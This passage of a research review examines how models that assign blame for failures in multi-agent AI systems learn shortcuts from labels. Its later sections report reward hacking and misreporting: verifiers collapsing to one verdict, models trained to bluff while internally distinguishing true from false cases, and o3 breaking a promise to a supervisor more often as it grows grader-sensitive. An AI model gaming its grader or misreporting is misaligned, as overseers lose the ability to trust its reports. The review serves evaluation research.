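With q at 10%, this is 34% for an error at step 5 and 86% for an error at step 20.

In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) tested replay on failures with a known cause. Their agent answered questions through several *hops*, each a round of searching and reading. They changed one fact in the evidence at a chosen hop, let the agent continue, and tried to locate the change by repairing one hop at a time, starting with the earliest. When the altered fact was at the second hop, they located it in 59% of 51 failures if they left the other hops unchanged after each repair, but in only 14% if they let the agent redo everything after the repaired hop.

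The difference probably arises because redoing the run from the first hop also replaces the altered evidence at the second, so the repair at the first hop appears to work even though nothing was wrong there. AgenTracer also reruns everything after the step it corrects. The effect should be weaker for errors an agent makes consistently, since a retriever that always prefers the 2015 estimate will choose it again in the rerun. The repairs in this experiment were fresh searches, so it supports the concern about reruns but doesn't test whether a corrector leaks the answer.

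There is also evidence that AgenTracer's labels contain real information about mistakes. Its analyser has to propose a minimal correction, which should exclude the most blatant hints. On one part of Who&When, the model trained on these labels also matched human labels in 42.9% of runs, while always naming the first step matched them in 15.9%. Labels that mostly blamed the first step would be unlikely to produce that result. However, AgenTracer also trained the model on injected errors, so the replay labels may not explain all of the improvement. The size of the bias depends on q, which researchers could measure by giving the corrector sound steps from runs with an injected error, once with the answer and once without it.

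Some replay methods reduce the problem. Shah draws a new action from the same agent instead of asking an informed corrector to write one. Canale and Soulis don't tell the diagnosing model why the run failed, and they remove or shorten free text in the action it proposes so that the model can't pass a plan to the agent.

*CausalFlow* (2026) replaces steps in failed runs and pairs each original step with the replacement that produced a success. It repaired 42.7% of failed runs this way, across more than 3,000 problems. If the original step was sound, the pair may still show an agent a better action, but using it as a blame label would train a model to call that step a mistake.

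### Faults that no agent committed

Sometimes the task itself is defective, with ambiguous instructions, tests that pass and fail at random, or a broken software environment. Benchmarks usually record only that the agent failed, so using the result as a label blames the agent for these defects. *Verifying the Verifiers* argues that training on such labels corrupts what the agent learns. In its 158 human annotations from two benchmarks, the rate of task defects differed significantly between the benchmarks. The amount of misplaced blame therefore depends partly on which benchmark developers choose.

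The paper's system, AutoTriage, uses a language model to separate task defects from agent errors. The researchers tested three models with three levels of access: the text alone, permission to read files, and a sandbox where they could run code and tests. The best combination, GPT-5.2 Codex with a sandbox, agreed with people at a kappa of 0.83. Running code helped some models more than others. The weaker models were biased towards blaming the task and produced plausible defenses of the agent instead of finding the cause. A developer who uses one of them to correct labels that always blame the agent could therefore introduce the opposite bias.

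*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the test and the environment before blaming an agent. Developers can rerun the same task, changing only the agent, the test setup or the environment each time, and check whether the failure recurs. This requires labels for causes other than agents. If a search service is down, an annotator who can choose only among the four agents will probably blame the retriever. A model trained on those labels can never name the search service, even when the log clearly shows the outage.

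### Labels that follow position

The high scores that Naagarajan and Streif reported for always blaming the last step come from τ-bench, a test in which a model acts as a customer-service agent for an airline or a shop. The agent succeeds if it leaves the company's database in the right state. Most of the failures were *omissions*, in which the agent stopped too early, often by passing the customer to a human.

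To label a failure, the researchers started with the list of correct database changes and looked for the agent's earliest change that made the right final state impossible to reach. When the agent failed by omission, no such change existed, because it could still have finished the job. The researchers then labeled the point where the agent gave up, which is at or near the end of the run. The last-step rule does well largely because of this convention, as Naagarajan and Streif acknowledge.

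In a larger set of 596 failures, replay could verify a decisive step in only 66, or 11.1%. It could do so for 36.4% of the airline failures and 2.3% of the shop failures. The researchers also tested fixed-position rules on 38 failures with a verified step. The best rule picked the right step in 44% of them, while a random guess would be right in about 42%, since many of the runs were short. Position predicted where the convention put the label, but it was almost no help in finding a step that replay had verified as decisive.

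The full audit covered 14 subsets of data from five benchmarks. These are some of the results for rules that always name the first, middle or last step:

| Data | Best rule | Accuracy | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench shop, Llama 8B | Last | 96% | 31% |
| τ-bench airline, Llama 8B | Last | 88% | 50% |
| τ-bench airline, Llama 70B | Last | 67% | 14% |
| τ-bench airline, Qwen 7B | Last | 15% | 11% |
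| Who&When, hand-built systems | Last | 12% | 4% |
| Who&When, automatically built systems | First | 16% | 12% |
| TRAIL, information retrieval | Middle | 10% | 6% |

The 88% result is less impressive than it looks, because 14 of those 34 failed runs had only one step. The Qwen agent worked on the same airline tasks but made harmful database changes more often, so its labels were less concentrated at the end. A different agent can therefore produce a different pattern of blame even if the tasks and labeling rule stay the same.

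Position predicts the labels less well on Who&When, but simple rules can still do better than those in the table. On the automatically built systems, always naming the second step was right in 26% of cases. If the same agent usually acted second, it would receive about a quarter of the labels. Those labels might be correct, since an agent that acts early may make many of the decisive errors.

### Measuring the gain over position

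Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting how much a model improves on the best rule that ignores the log. Their method has four steps:

1. Score the rules that always name the first, middle or last step, along with a random guess.
2. Split the runs at random into two halves. Use one half to find which fixed rule does best, and measure that rule's accuracy on the other. Repeat this with many different splits and average the results, so that the rule gets no advantage from being chosen on the data used to test it.
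3. Subtract the rule's accuracy from the model's. Report the uncertainty in this difference, and test whether it could be due to chance.
4. If the comparison covers several models or datasets, apply a statistical correction for the number of tests.

A model that always names the last step can't score above zero on average. A positive score means the model used information beyond these three positions, though a more elaborate rule about position could also achieve it. A score of zero or less doesn't show that a model ignored the log, because it may have read the log and still done worse than a very successful fixed rule.

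Several published systems pass this test. On the automatically built systems in Who&When, the reasoning-based system RAFFLES found the labeled step in 51.6% of runs, 3.2 times the rate for always naming the first step. AgenTracer also did clearly better than that rule, finding the labeled step in 42.9% of runs when given the right answer to the task and 37.3% without it. All three results also beat the stronger rule of always naming the second step, with RAFFLES's rate about twice that rule's.

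Results were weaker on the hand-built systems. AgenTracer's accuracy was 20.7%, against 12.1% for always naming the last step, but with only 58 runs the difference could be chance. The original Who&When paper's best result there was 8.6%, which is worse than that rule. Overall, six of ten published results on the two parts of Who&When were convincingly better than guessing from position alone. Naagarajan and Streif also made 30 comparisons using methods they ran themselves. Six gains survived the statistical correction, and all six came from language models looking for the first error in written solutions to mathematics problems, not from agent logs.

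### When the noisiest component is usually guilty

Engineers faced a similar problem before they built systems from language models. Many large websites consist of *microservices*, small programs that each do one job and call one another. Researchers test root-cause models by injecting a fault into one service and checking whether the model finds it.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a simple competing method, SimpleRCA. It raises an alert when a service has an unusually high measurement, a slow response or a burst of error messages, and blames the service with the most alerts. Unlike a fixed-position rule, it uses evidence from the failure, but it ranks services only by how visible their symptoms are.

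Fang and colleagues tested SimpleRCA on 11 datasets from four public benchmarks. On seven of them, its first choice was right more often than the leading published method's. On one of the two datasets from the Nezha benchmark, for example, its first choice was right 93% of the time, compared with 87%. But six of the seven wins were over BARO, which uses only numerical measurements, while SimpleRCA also uses logs and records of requests. SimpleRCA lost on the other four datasets, by the most on the two from Eadro, where the trained model scored 99% and 97% and SimpleRCA scored 81% and 83%. They attribute Eadro's high scores largely to overlap between the patterns in its training and test data.

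SimpleRCA did well because the faulty service usually had the strongest symptoms. In 68% of the 737 cases, only the service with the injected fault had pronounced symptoms. In another 18%, no service did, and in the remaining 14%, another service had stronger symptoms than the faulty one. The experimenters knew where they had injected each fault, so the labels could all be correct, but training on them could still reward a model for blaming whichever service had the strongest symptoms.

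Fang and colleagues then built a harder benchmark on a ticket-booking system with 50 services. They injected 9,152 faults and kept the 1,430 that users would notice. Requests passed through longer chains of services than in most of the older benchmarks, so symptoms could appear far from their cause. The published models' first choices were correct 21% of the time on average, and the best model reached 37%. SimpleRCA fell to 28%, though its top five choices included the faulty service in 80% of cases, more than any other method's. Visibility was still useful for listing suspects but much less reliable for identifying the faulty service.

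Eadro's accuracy fell to 16%. Fang and colleagues had retrained it on the new data before testing it, so the low score shows that the new task was difficult for Eadro, but not whether it had learned to blame the noisiest service in the old data.

### From predictable labels to learned shortcuts

The same distinction applies to the audit of position. The audit shows that a model could get many τ-bench labels right without understanding the failures, but a trained model might still reach its answers by reading the log. A positive gain over position doesn't fully rule out scapegoating either. The model might find the mistake in clear logs and blame the same position whenever a log is unclear, as in the default guess.

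Models not trained on the labels can also do badly because they don't know the labeling convention. Naagarajan and Streif asked GPT-4o to find the decisive step in 32 longer airline failures. It named one of the first two steps in 18 of them and matched the late label in 6. They then gave Mistral 24B the same kind of task, with and without an explanation that an omission should be labeled at the point where the agent gives up. The explanation raised its accuracy from 41% to 85% on the Llama 8B runs and from 5% to 31% on the Llama 70B runs.

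A model that learns where the labels go can therefore score much higher without getting better at finding what went wrong. Training on the labels could have the same effect. Showing that it does requires moving or removing the cue while leaving the mistake in place, then checking whether the trained model's answer follows the cue. Xu and Gao include a test of this kind in their audit of Who&When Pro, AFTraj and Aegis.

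## Training experiments: what models learn from blame labels

Xu and Gao ran the most direct test so far of whether blame labels teach models to rely on a cue. Their audit has four tests, which work on any benchmark that labels a faulty step or component:

- In *input restriction*, a simple predictor sees only part of each log, such as one step at a time. If it still finds the labeled step, that part contains a cue.
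- *Cue following* means moving the cue but not the mistake, and checking whether a model's answer moves too.
- *Residual accuracy* is a model's accuracy on the runs that a cue-based predictor gets wrong.
- *Aggregation* means recalculating scores with a different mix of failures or a different measure, and checking whether the ranking of methods changes.

### Logs whose reasoning stops at the error

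The audit's training experiment used 311 runs from Who&When Pro in which an agent called ALFAgent plays a text game about household tasks. Each run has 30 steps and one injected error. In one run, the agent is looking for a cellphone, finds a CD and decides to accept the CD instead. In another, it sets off to put a book on the sofa without having found the book. A reader has to compare that step with earlier ones to catch the second mistake.

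The benchmark's creators injected each error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run continue. In ALFAgent, the recorded reasoning happens to stop at the step with the error in 310 of the 311 runs, so a rule that names the last step with any reasoning is right 99.7% of the time without using the content of that reasoning.

The errors can also be identified from their wording. A classifier that scored each step by its words, without access to the other steps, found all 311 errors. It gave high weights to common words such as "already", "so" and "now". On 3,276 runs from another system, smolagents, where the reasoning almost always continues to the end, it found 95% of the errors. Xu and Gao could not tell whether the classifier was detecting plainly stated mistakes or traces of the injection. In either case, a model could score highly without comparing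 steps.

These two systems supply 57% of the 6,257 text runs in Who&When Pro. *ReCast* trains and tests on all of those runs, and keeps runs of the same task together in either the training set or the test set. This prevents a model from succeeding by memorizing tasks, but the cues appear in both sets.

### Moving the cue

Xu and Gao fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B to output the labeled step. They trained each model twice, with different random seeds, and tested it on tasks it had not seen in training. All four trained models scored between 99.7% and 100%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1, which had no such training.

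The researchers then filled every empty reasoning field after the error with a sentence about the task, so that the reasoning ran to step 30. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote these sentences to give each action a purpose. The original text stayed the same, including the mistake. These are the percentages of runs in which each model found the error:

| Model | Original log | Reasoning added after the error |
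|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 58.8 | 54.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, zero-shot | 57.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning | 51.4 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning (two runs) | 99.7 and 99.7 | 64.0 and 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B before fine-tuning | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B after fine-tuning (two runs) | 100.0 and 99.7 | 2.3 and 0.6 |
| Word classifier, one step at a time | 100.0 | 91.0 |

The fine-tuned models lost 31 to 99 points, while the two zero-shot judges lost at most 9. The added text might have misled any reader to some extent, but the word classifier, which can't detect where the reasoning stops, lost only 9 points.

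A further check used one generic sentence saying that the run continues. Adding it to the empty fields after the error lowered the fine-tuned models' scores by between 1 and 59 points. Adding it to every step before the error did not lower scores in the two models tested, so its position mattered more than its wording.

The smaller model did worse than before training. The larger one still did 17 to 22 points better on the altered logs than before fine-tuning, so it had learned something besides where the reasoning stops. It may have learned to understand mistakes better, or it may have learned the wording of injected errors, which was enough for the word classifier to find 91% of them.

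These results complicate the theory of the training reward. The labels were correct by construction, and the truthful answer earned the full reward. However, a rule based on where the reasoning stops also gave the correct answer in nearly every run, so a model that used the rule would earn almost the same reward as one that diagnosed the failure.

### Why the answers missed the new boundary

Write f(X) for the step that a model names when it reads log X, c(X) for the step that the cue points to, and X′ for the altered log. The *follow rate* is

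F = P( f(X′) = c(X′) | f(X) = c(X) and c(X′) ≠ c(X) ).

The follow rate, F, is the fraction of runs in which the model's answer moved to the cue's new position, counting only runs in which the model first named the step at the cue and the cue then moved. A model that always names the last step with reasoning has a follow rate of 1.

When the added sentences moved the end of the reasoning to step 30, the follow rate was zero for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 and at most 8.4% for the fine-tuned models, even though one of the fine-tuned models had lost 99 points. Every answer the fine-tuned models lost had moved past the error, but few had moved as far as step 30.

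No ALFAgent run has its error at step 30, so 30 was never a correct answer in training. Of the 613 answers that the two 1.5B models got right before fine-tuning and wrong after it, 391 changed to step 29. A model would behave this way if it had learned to pick the end of the reasoning but never to answer 30.

The intervention may also have removed part of the cue. In the original logs, the error was the last step with reasoning before a run of blanks. Filling in the blanks created a new last step with reasoning but left no blanks after it, so a model that had relied on the change from text to blank would no longer have had that cue.

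The generic sentence produced clearer evidence that models still used the old boundary. The two fine-tuned 8B models lost 45 correct answers in total, and in all 45 cases they instead blamed the step immediately after the error, where the agent's own reasoning had ended and the inserted sentence first appeared. A model can therefore depend on a cue without following it when it moves, so Xu and Gao also measure the loss of accuracy.

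### Injected errors and natural ones

AFTraj, the second benchmark in the audit, mixes injected errors with failures that agents produced on their own. A method reads each run one turn at a time and raises an alarm when it detects a mistake. Its answer is the turn that it blames in its first alarm. The test set has 108 injected and 55 natural failures, and Xu and Gao report these accuracies:

| Method | Injected | Natural | All |
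|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, current turn only (trained) | 66% | 20% | 50% |
| Probe on Qwen3-8B's activations (trained) | 78% | 31% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B, zero-shot | 38% | 58% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 48% | 55% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, zero-shot | 64% | 55% | 61% |

The probe, trained on AFTraj's labels, scored 40 points higher than prompting Qwen3-8B itself on injected failures, but 27 points lower on natural ones. Its overall score was still 17 points higher because two thirds of the test failures were injected.

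This comparison does not isolate the effect of training. The probe raises alarms by a different rule, and its training set had about twice as many injected failures as natural ones. All the coding failures in the test were injected, so some of the gap may come from the type of task. However, the prompted model also beat the probe by 22 points on the 46 natural failures from general agent tasks, with a 95% interval from 5 to 39 points. A developer choosing by overall score alone would have picked the method that was worse at diagnosing natural failures.

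The tie between GPT-4.1 and the word classifier hides a similar difference. Each was right on 82 of the 163 failures, but both were right on only 36. Each was therefore right on 46 failures that the other missed, and these cancel out when their overall accuracies are compared. GPT-4.1's residual accuracy, measured on the 81 failures that the classifier missed, was 57%.

The mix of failures also decides which method comes first. If injected failures make up a fraction w of the test, the probe leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by

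13.9w − 23.6(1 − w) points.

The lead disappears when w is 63%, and w is 66% in the released test. With so few failures, the crossing point could be anywhere from 38% to 92%. But if every failure were natural, as in ordinary use, DeepSeek V4 Pro would be about 24 points ahead.

Part of the reason may be that injected errors are easier to recognize from their wording. In a separate experiment on 468 failures from general agent tasks, Xu and Gao compared a classifier that read a turn's words with one that saw little more than the turn's position, length and speaker. The classifier that read the words was more accurate on injected errors (64% against 45%) but not on natural ones (58% against 63%).

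### When accusing everyone scores well

A benchmark can also reward indiscriminate blame through its scoring measure. Aegis asks for the full set of faulty agents in a conversation, and one of its measures is *micro-F1*. This measure pools all the accusations in the test and combines two quantities. Precision is the fraction of accused agents that were at fault, and recall is the fraction of faulty agents that the model accused. With P for precision and R for recall,

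F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose exactly one of the four agents in the census system is at fault each time. Accusing all four gives a precision of 25% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 40%. A model that names one agent and is right a third of the time has an F1 of 33%. If developers used F1 as a reward, a model would score higher by accusing everyone until it could name the culprit more than 40% of the time.

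Xu and Gao found nearly the same problem in 600 Aegis conversations. Accusing every agent scored 49.2% on micro-F1 and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of conversations, compared with 1.5% for accusing everyone. Agents' names were spelled differently in some labels than in the conversations. After they corrected differences in capitals and spacing, GPT-4.1 led by 4.3 points on micro-F1 and by 19.5 points on naming the exact set.

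Nobody trained a model on micro-F1 in this test, so the test shows only what the measure would reward. A model trained on micro-F1 would blame innocent components too often, even if it never singled one out.

### AgenTracer before and after training

The AgenTracer experiment covered more kinds of systems and used reinforcement learning with the partial-credit reward. Zhang and colleagues collected 4,655 runs from six multi-agent systems. From these they produced 2,476 failures with a labeled step: 1,288 from coding, 630 from mathematics and 558 from general agent tasks. DeepSeek-R1 proposed the corrections for the replay labels and designed the injected errors. The researchers kept about a tenth of the data for testing and trained Qwen3-8B on the rest.

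They then tested it on Who&When, whose human labels played no part in the training. The following scores are for the harder version of the test, in which the model doesn't receive the right answer to the task:

| Part of Who&When | What the model must name | Qwen3-8B before training | AgenTracer | Best other model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically built systems | Agent | 60.3% | 63.7% | 65.1% |
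| Automatically built systems | Step | 5.6% | 37.3% | 38.8% |
| Hand-built systems | Agent | 39.5% | 63.8% | 60.4% |
| Hand-built systems | Step | 3.5% | 20.7% | 19.0% |

This is better evidence of diagnosis than the scores on ALFAgent. Training improved all four scores on human-labeled failures, where a cue found only in the researchers' own injected errors would not help. However, the benchmark is still related to the training data. Both include tasks from GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and the benchmark's automatically built systems run on AG2, a successor to one of the frameworks used in training.

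On the automatically built systems, training raised the model's accuracy in identifying the step where the error occurred by 32 points, but its accuracy in identifying the responsible agent by only 3 points, or about four runs. On the hand-built systems, both scores rose substantially.

General models can now reach AgenTracer's scores without training on blame labels. The best zero-shot scores that Zheng and colleagues reported are higher than AgenTracer's on both short and long logs, though the comparison is rough because their long logs were shorter on average.

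Later models trained on AgenTracer's labels can pick up any biases in them. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) filtered the dataset to 1,818 failures and trained on 1,618 of them, nearly half of its 3,400 training examples. Its four test benchmarks are separate from the training data, so testing should reveal whether a model relies on cues found only in that data. Biases common to several benchmarks, such as a tendency to blame early steps, could still go unnoticed.

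### Repairs as evidence of diagnosis

If AgenTracer identifies real causes, its output should help failing systems improve. Zhang and colleagues tested this with three multi-agent systems. After a failure, they gave the system AgenTracer's written reasoning and let it try again, for up to three rounds. The gains mentioned earlier ranged from 4.8 points for OWL, a system for general assistant tasks, to 14.2 points for MaAS on mathematics problems. AgenTracer didn't have the right answers, so it couldn't simply pass them on.

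The researchers compared this feedback with two older methods, Self-Refine and CRITIC, in which GPT-4.1 criticized the failed attempt. Neither helped much, and CRITIC lowered MaAS's score on GAIA by 5.5 points after three rounds. More attempts and criticism alone were therefore not enough to produce the gains.

But the feedback also included AgenTracer's reasoning, which could contain useful advice about the task even if it named the wrong agent. In the census example, "the coder should check that both figures come from a census" names the wrong agent but might still lead the system to the right answer.

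The gains show that AgenTracer's comments were useful, but they are weaker evidence that it blamed the right component or that training on blame labels made the difference. A stronger test would keep the advice the same and change only the name of the accused agent. If the gains then disappeared, that would show they depended on correct blame. The experiment did not include this test or compare AgenTracer's feedback with feedback from Qwen3-8B before its training.

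### A method that uses no blame labels

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, locate errors without training a model on blame at all. They use two versions of an existing language model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after it. Both read the failed run, and the method compares how likely each version considers every action. For an action a in situation s, the score is

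A(s, a) = β log [ π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ],

where π is the probability under the later version, π₀ is the probability under the earlier one, and β is a positive constant. If the later version is optimal for its training objective, this score equals the action's *advantage*, which is how much better it is than the model's average action in that situation. The method blames the step with the lowest score.

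Oh and colleagues' method was about as good as AgenTracer at finding the labeled step in runs from Who&When's hand-built systems. AgenTracer got only 12 of those 58 runs right, so matching it is a modest achievement. Oh and colleagues also chose the best way of combining the scores for each task, which makes their results look better than if they had fixed one way in advance. Still, the method performed similarly without learning from annotators' habits or traces of fault injection.

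A method that doesn't use blame labels can still be biased. In one customer-service run, the later version gave low probabilities to correct tool calls, probably because tool commands are rarer than ordinary prose. A method that used only that version and blamed the least likely step would have picked a correct tool call. Comparing the two versions corrected this, because the earlier version also gave the commands low probabilities.

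### From blamed steps to blamed components

The fine-tuned models in the ALFAgent experiment learned to rely on a feature of the log rather than forming a lasting preference for one named component. Because ALFAgent is a single agent, their wrong answers blamed the wrong step, never another agent. In a system with several agents, a model that relied on the same feature would blame whichever agent acted where the reasoning stopped. If that were usually the checker, the checker would become a scapegoat because of its position, and the model might stop blaming it if it were moved, but not if it were only renamed.

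Models can concentrate blame on one step even without training on blame labels. In the same audit, Xu and Gao tested GPT-4.1 on 748 failed runs of EVA, an agent that answers questions about videos. GPT-4.1 blamed the final step in 744 runs, although that was the labeled step in only 400. Because GPT-4.1 wasn't trained on these labels, this excess doesn't count as scapegoating under the definition used here. The comparison of ALFAgent models before and after fine-tuning is stronger evidence because it separates what the models learned from the labels from what they already did.

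The published results for AgenTracer don't show whether training made it more likely to blame particular agents. When it wasn't given the correct answer to the task, it named the wrong agent in about 36% of runs on both parts of Who&When. Its accuracy would be the same whether those false accusations were spread evenly or fell mostly on one agent. Zhang and colleagues don't report how the accusations were distributed, and Naagarajan and Streif could not run the model because its weights are not public.

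## Evidence on reward hacking: do models misreport what they can detect?

The fine-tuned judges in the ALFAgent experiment relied on a cue that happened to match correct labels. Reinforcement learning could also teach a model to name whichever component its grader rewards it for naming, even when it can detect that a different one is at fault. No published study appears to have documented a blame-assigning model doing this.

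Few models trained to assign blame have had the opportunity to game their reward by misreporting. Zhang and colleagues compared AgenTracer's answers with stored labels, so there was no grader to persuade. *Aegis* (2025), which introduced the Aegis benchmark, also trains on labels, with a reward designed to resist gaming. The model lists pairs of an agent and an error type. It gets full credit for a correct pair and partial credit, but only once, for the right agent or the right error type. It loses points for false accusations, repeats and overlong lists. The formula still has a small gap. If the retriever used a bad source and the model accuses the coder of using a bad source, the model gets credit for the error type and no penalty for accusing the wrong agent. Nobody has reported a model exploiting this.

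The closest evidence comes from neighboring tasks, in which developers train models to check proofs, programs and solutions to mathematics problems.

### Verifiers that settle on one verdict

In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to judge whether mathematical solutions were right. In one experiment, about 75% of the training solutions were wrong, and the model soon drifted towards calling every solution wrong. The theory of the training reward predicts this default guess, since a model can get about 75% of the available reward without reading the solutions. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions solved the problem.

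Other verifiers have avoided this collapse. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) describes a model that criticizes its own reasoning as it goes. The model marked 23% of its steps as wrong, close to the estimated true rate of 19%. It therefore wasn't giving every step the same verdict, although the similar rates don't show that it flagged the right steps.

*RH-Detect* (2026) describes a model trained to estimate the probability p that another model had engaged in reward hacking. Its reward was 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if hacking occurred and 0 if it didn't. Unlike a reward for naming a single component, this lets the model express doubt. The model's answers did not drift towards an extreme during training, but its average reward was only about 0.7 to 0.8. Always answering 50% would earn 0.75, so the stable training is weak evidence that the model learned to detect hacking. Its improvement on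 unfamiliar data was not statistically significant.

Rewarding a critic for the effects of its comments can also fail. *Critique-RL* (2025) tested three rewards based on a second model's answers before and after it read the critic's comments. None made the critic much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and critics could become too conservative, encouraging the second model to keep its answer. A blame-assigner rewarded for repairs would have a similar safe option if it also read successful runs, because recommending no change can't break a run that worked.

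### Right verdicts with bad reasons

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined judges that compare two responses and name the better one. The judges often chose the right response but gave a flawed explanation. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a judge with 7 billion parameters. This mismatch was very rare in mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right number, whereas a random guess between two responses is right half the time.

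Failure attribution has the same weakness when there are few components. A random guess among the four agents in the census example is right a quarter of the time. If a model names the retriever for an irrelevant reason and that answer matches the label, the reward reinforces both the answer and the reason. The rates in this study are approximate because Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each explanation by its similarity to a human's, so it could have marked a valid but different criticism as flawed.

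Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, identified the same risk while training a verifier for mathematical proofs. The verifier lists the problems in a proof and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. If experts gave the proof a score s and the verifier gives it s′, the reward is

R = 1 − |s′ − s|.

A verifier can therefore earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score and inventing the flaw. Shao and colleagues don't report how often this happened. They trained a second model to check whether the listed problems existed and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its scores were no more accurate than before, so tracking score accuracy alone would have missed the change. But the second model supplied the reward and also measured the improvement, so some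 of the gain may come from the verifier learning what that model accepts.

### Training against a grader that makes mistakes

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a short training run in which the grader accepted some wrong answers. The share of answers that the grader accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same pattern appeared in all five repetitions. Wrong answers already made up more than half of the accepted ones before this training began, so the reward amplified something the model already did often, as in the "python" experiment by Egashira and colleagues.

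Grading each step of a solution is similar to failure attribution. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small model on competition mathematics using only scores from graders that do this. The model scored above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems, and about 43% of the gain in score came from style. A model this small would solve few of these problems anyway, so its low accuracy is weaker evidence of reward hacking than its near-perfect scores.

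One grader rewarded elaborate but faulty reasoning, while the other, which looks for the first mistake, rewarded short answers that avoided mistakes by containing almost nothing. A blame-assigner in a multi-agent system could play the same role as the second grader. If developers penalized agents for every step the blame-assigner faulted, the agents might learn to log less that it could criticize, which would shift blame to agents that explain their work.

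Even a reward for correct verdicts can be hard to learn from when it depends on a judge's decision. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded for matching the truth, but it progressed slowly when it was rewarded for convincing a judge model of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent or too reluctant to change its verdict. The experiment shows an ability going unused, but it doesn't test misreporting because neither reward favored false verdicts.

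### When one verdict pays without proof

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, deliberately gave models a reason to misreport. In one task, a model decides whether a short Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, and it receives r only if a program confirms the failure. If it answers "correct", it receives b without any check. For a buggy function, "correct" is what they call a bluff, which always pays b. If the model's inputs work with probability p, the honest answer pays pr on average. It is therefore the better-paid answer when

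pr / b > 1.

A model trained to assign blame could face the same choice. Suppose developers can replay the coder's steps but not those of an outside search service. They give the model a reward of 1 for blaming the coder if the proposed repair works, and 0.6 for any plausible accusation against the service. When the coder is at fault and the model's repairs work half the time, blaming the coder earns 0.5 on average, so blaming the service earns more. If the repairs worked 70% of the time, blaming the coder would earn more. The service is convenient to blame because nobody can test the accusation, and a model that is worse at repairs gains more reward by blaming it.

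Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on logic puzzles, Python functions and school mathematics, in seven combinations of task and model. They measured p before reinforcement learning began. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they defined as giving the honest verdict on at most 20% of the relevant items. Some runs with ratios slightly below 1 also avoided collapse, because the check rewarded only valid evidence and the model learned to produce more of it, which raised p. To confirm this, they replaced the check with a lottery that gave the same average reward at the start of training. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the checked runs did not.

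Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily also caused false accusations. When the ratio was 3, the two code models recognized only 45% and 52% of correct functions as correct, down from 80% and 74%. In the search-service example, a very large reward for proven faults in the coder could lead the model to blame the coder when the service had failed.

The researchers also used the puzzles to test what the models could still detect. Each puzzle asks whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained a linear probe to tell from a model's activations whether the statement followed. They then applied the probe, unchanged, to ten models that had collapsed into answering "derivable" when the statement did not follow. Given one random puzzle whose statement followed and one whose statement did not, the probe ranked the two correctly 92–99%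 of the time. The puzzles came in pairs that differed by one term in one rule, so length and layout could not reveal the answer.

These models had learned to give a false verdict while keeping internal information that distinguished the true cases from the false ones. This is the closest any experiment here comes to trained misreporting. But the internal signal had also shifted: at its original cutoff, the probe classified 55–98% of the underivable puzzles as "derivable", as the models' answers now did. The result is therefore more complicated than models holding the right answer and stating the opposite. The experiment also used small models and a reward designed to favor bluffing, so it shows that training can produce this result but not how often ordinary training does.

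### Sensitivity to what the grader wants

A model may bluff out of habit, without representing the grader at all. A model is *reward-seeking* only if its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues measured this at four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training.

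They fine-tuned copies of the model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. For the other, they reversed these preferences. The opposite preferences matter because a model that learned only what the grader likes might infer that everyone else likes it too.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, and then faced a coding task that it could complete only by using it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

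| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The trend also appeared in trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, models at later stages sided more with the grader against users, company leaders or a fictional European law. Their choices changed much less when those other authorities conflicted with each other. Models trained to cheat on software tests also became more sensitive to the grader. On one measure of coding style, the average effect rose from 33 to 86 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

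The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and none of the models assigned blame. It still matters for blame-assigners because developers usually build them from general models that have already been through reinforcement learning. Such a model could already be sensitive to graders before it is given any failure logs.

### What probes find in judges that nobody trained

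Zheng and colleagues began their probing study by measuring the models' answers. These are the percentages of Who&When logs on which some of the models named the labeled agent and step:

| Model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62 | 51 | 57 | 25 |
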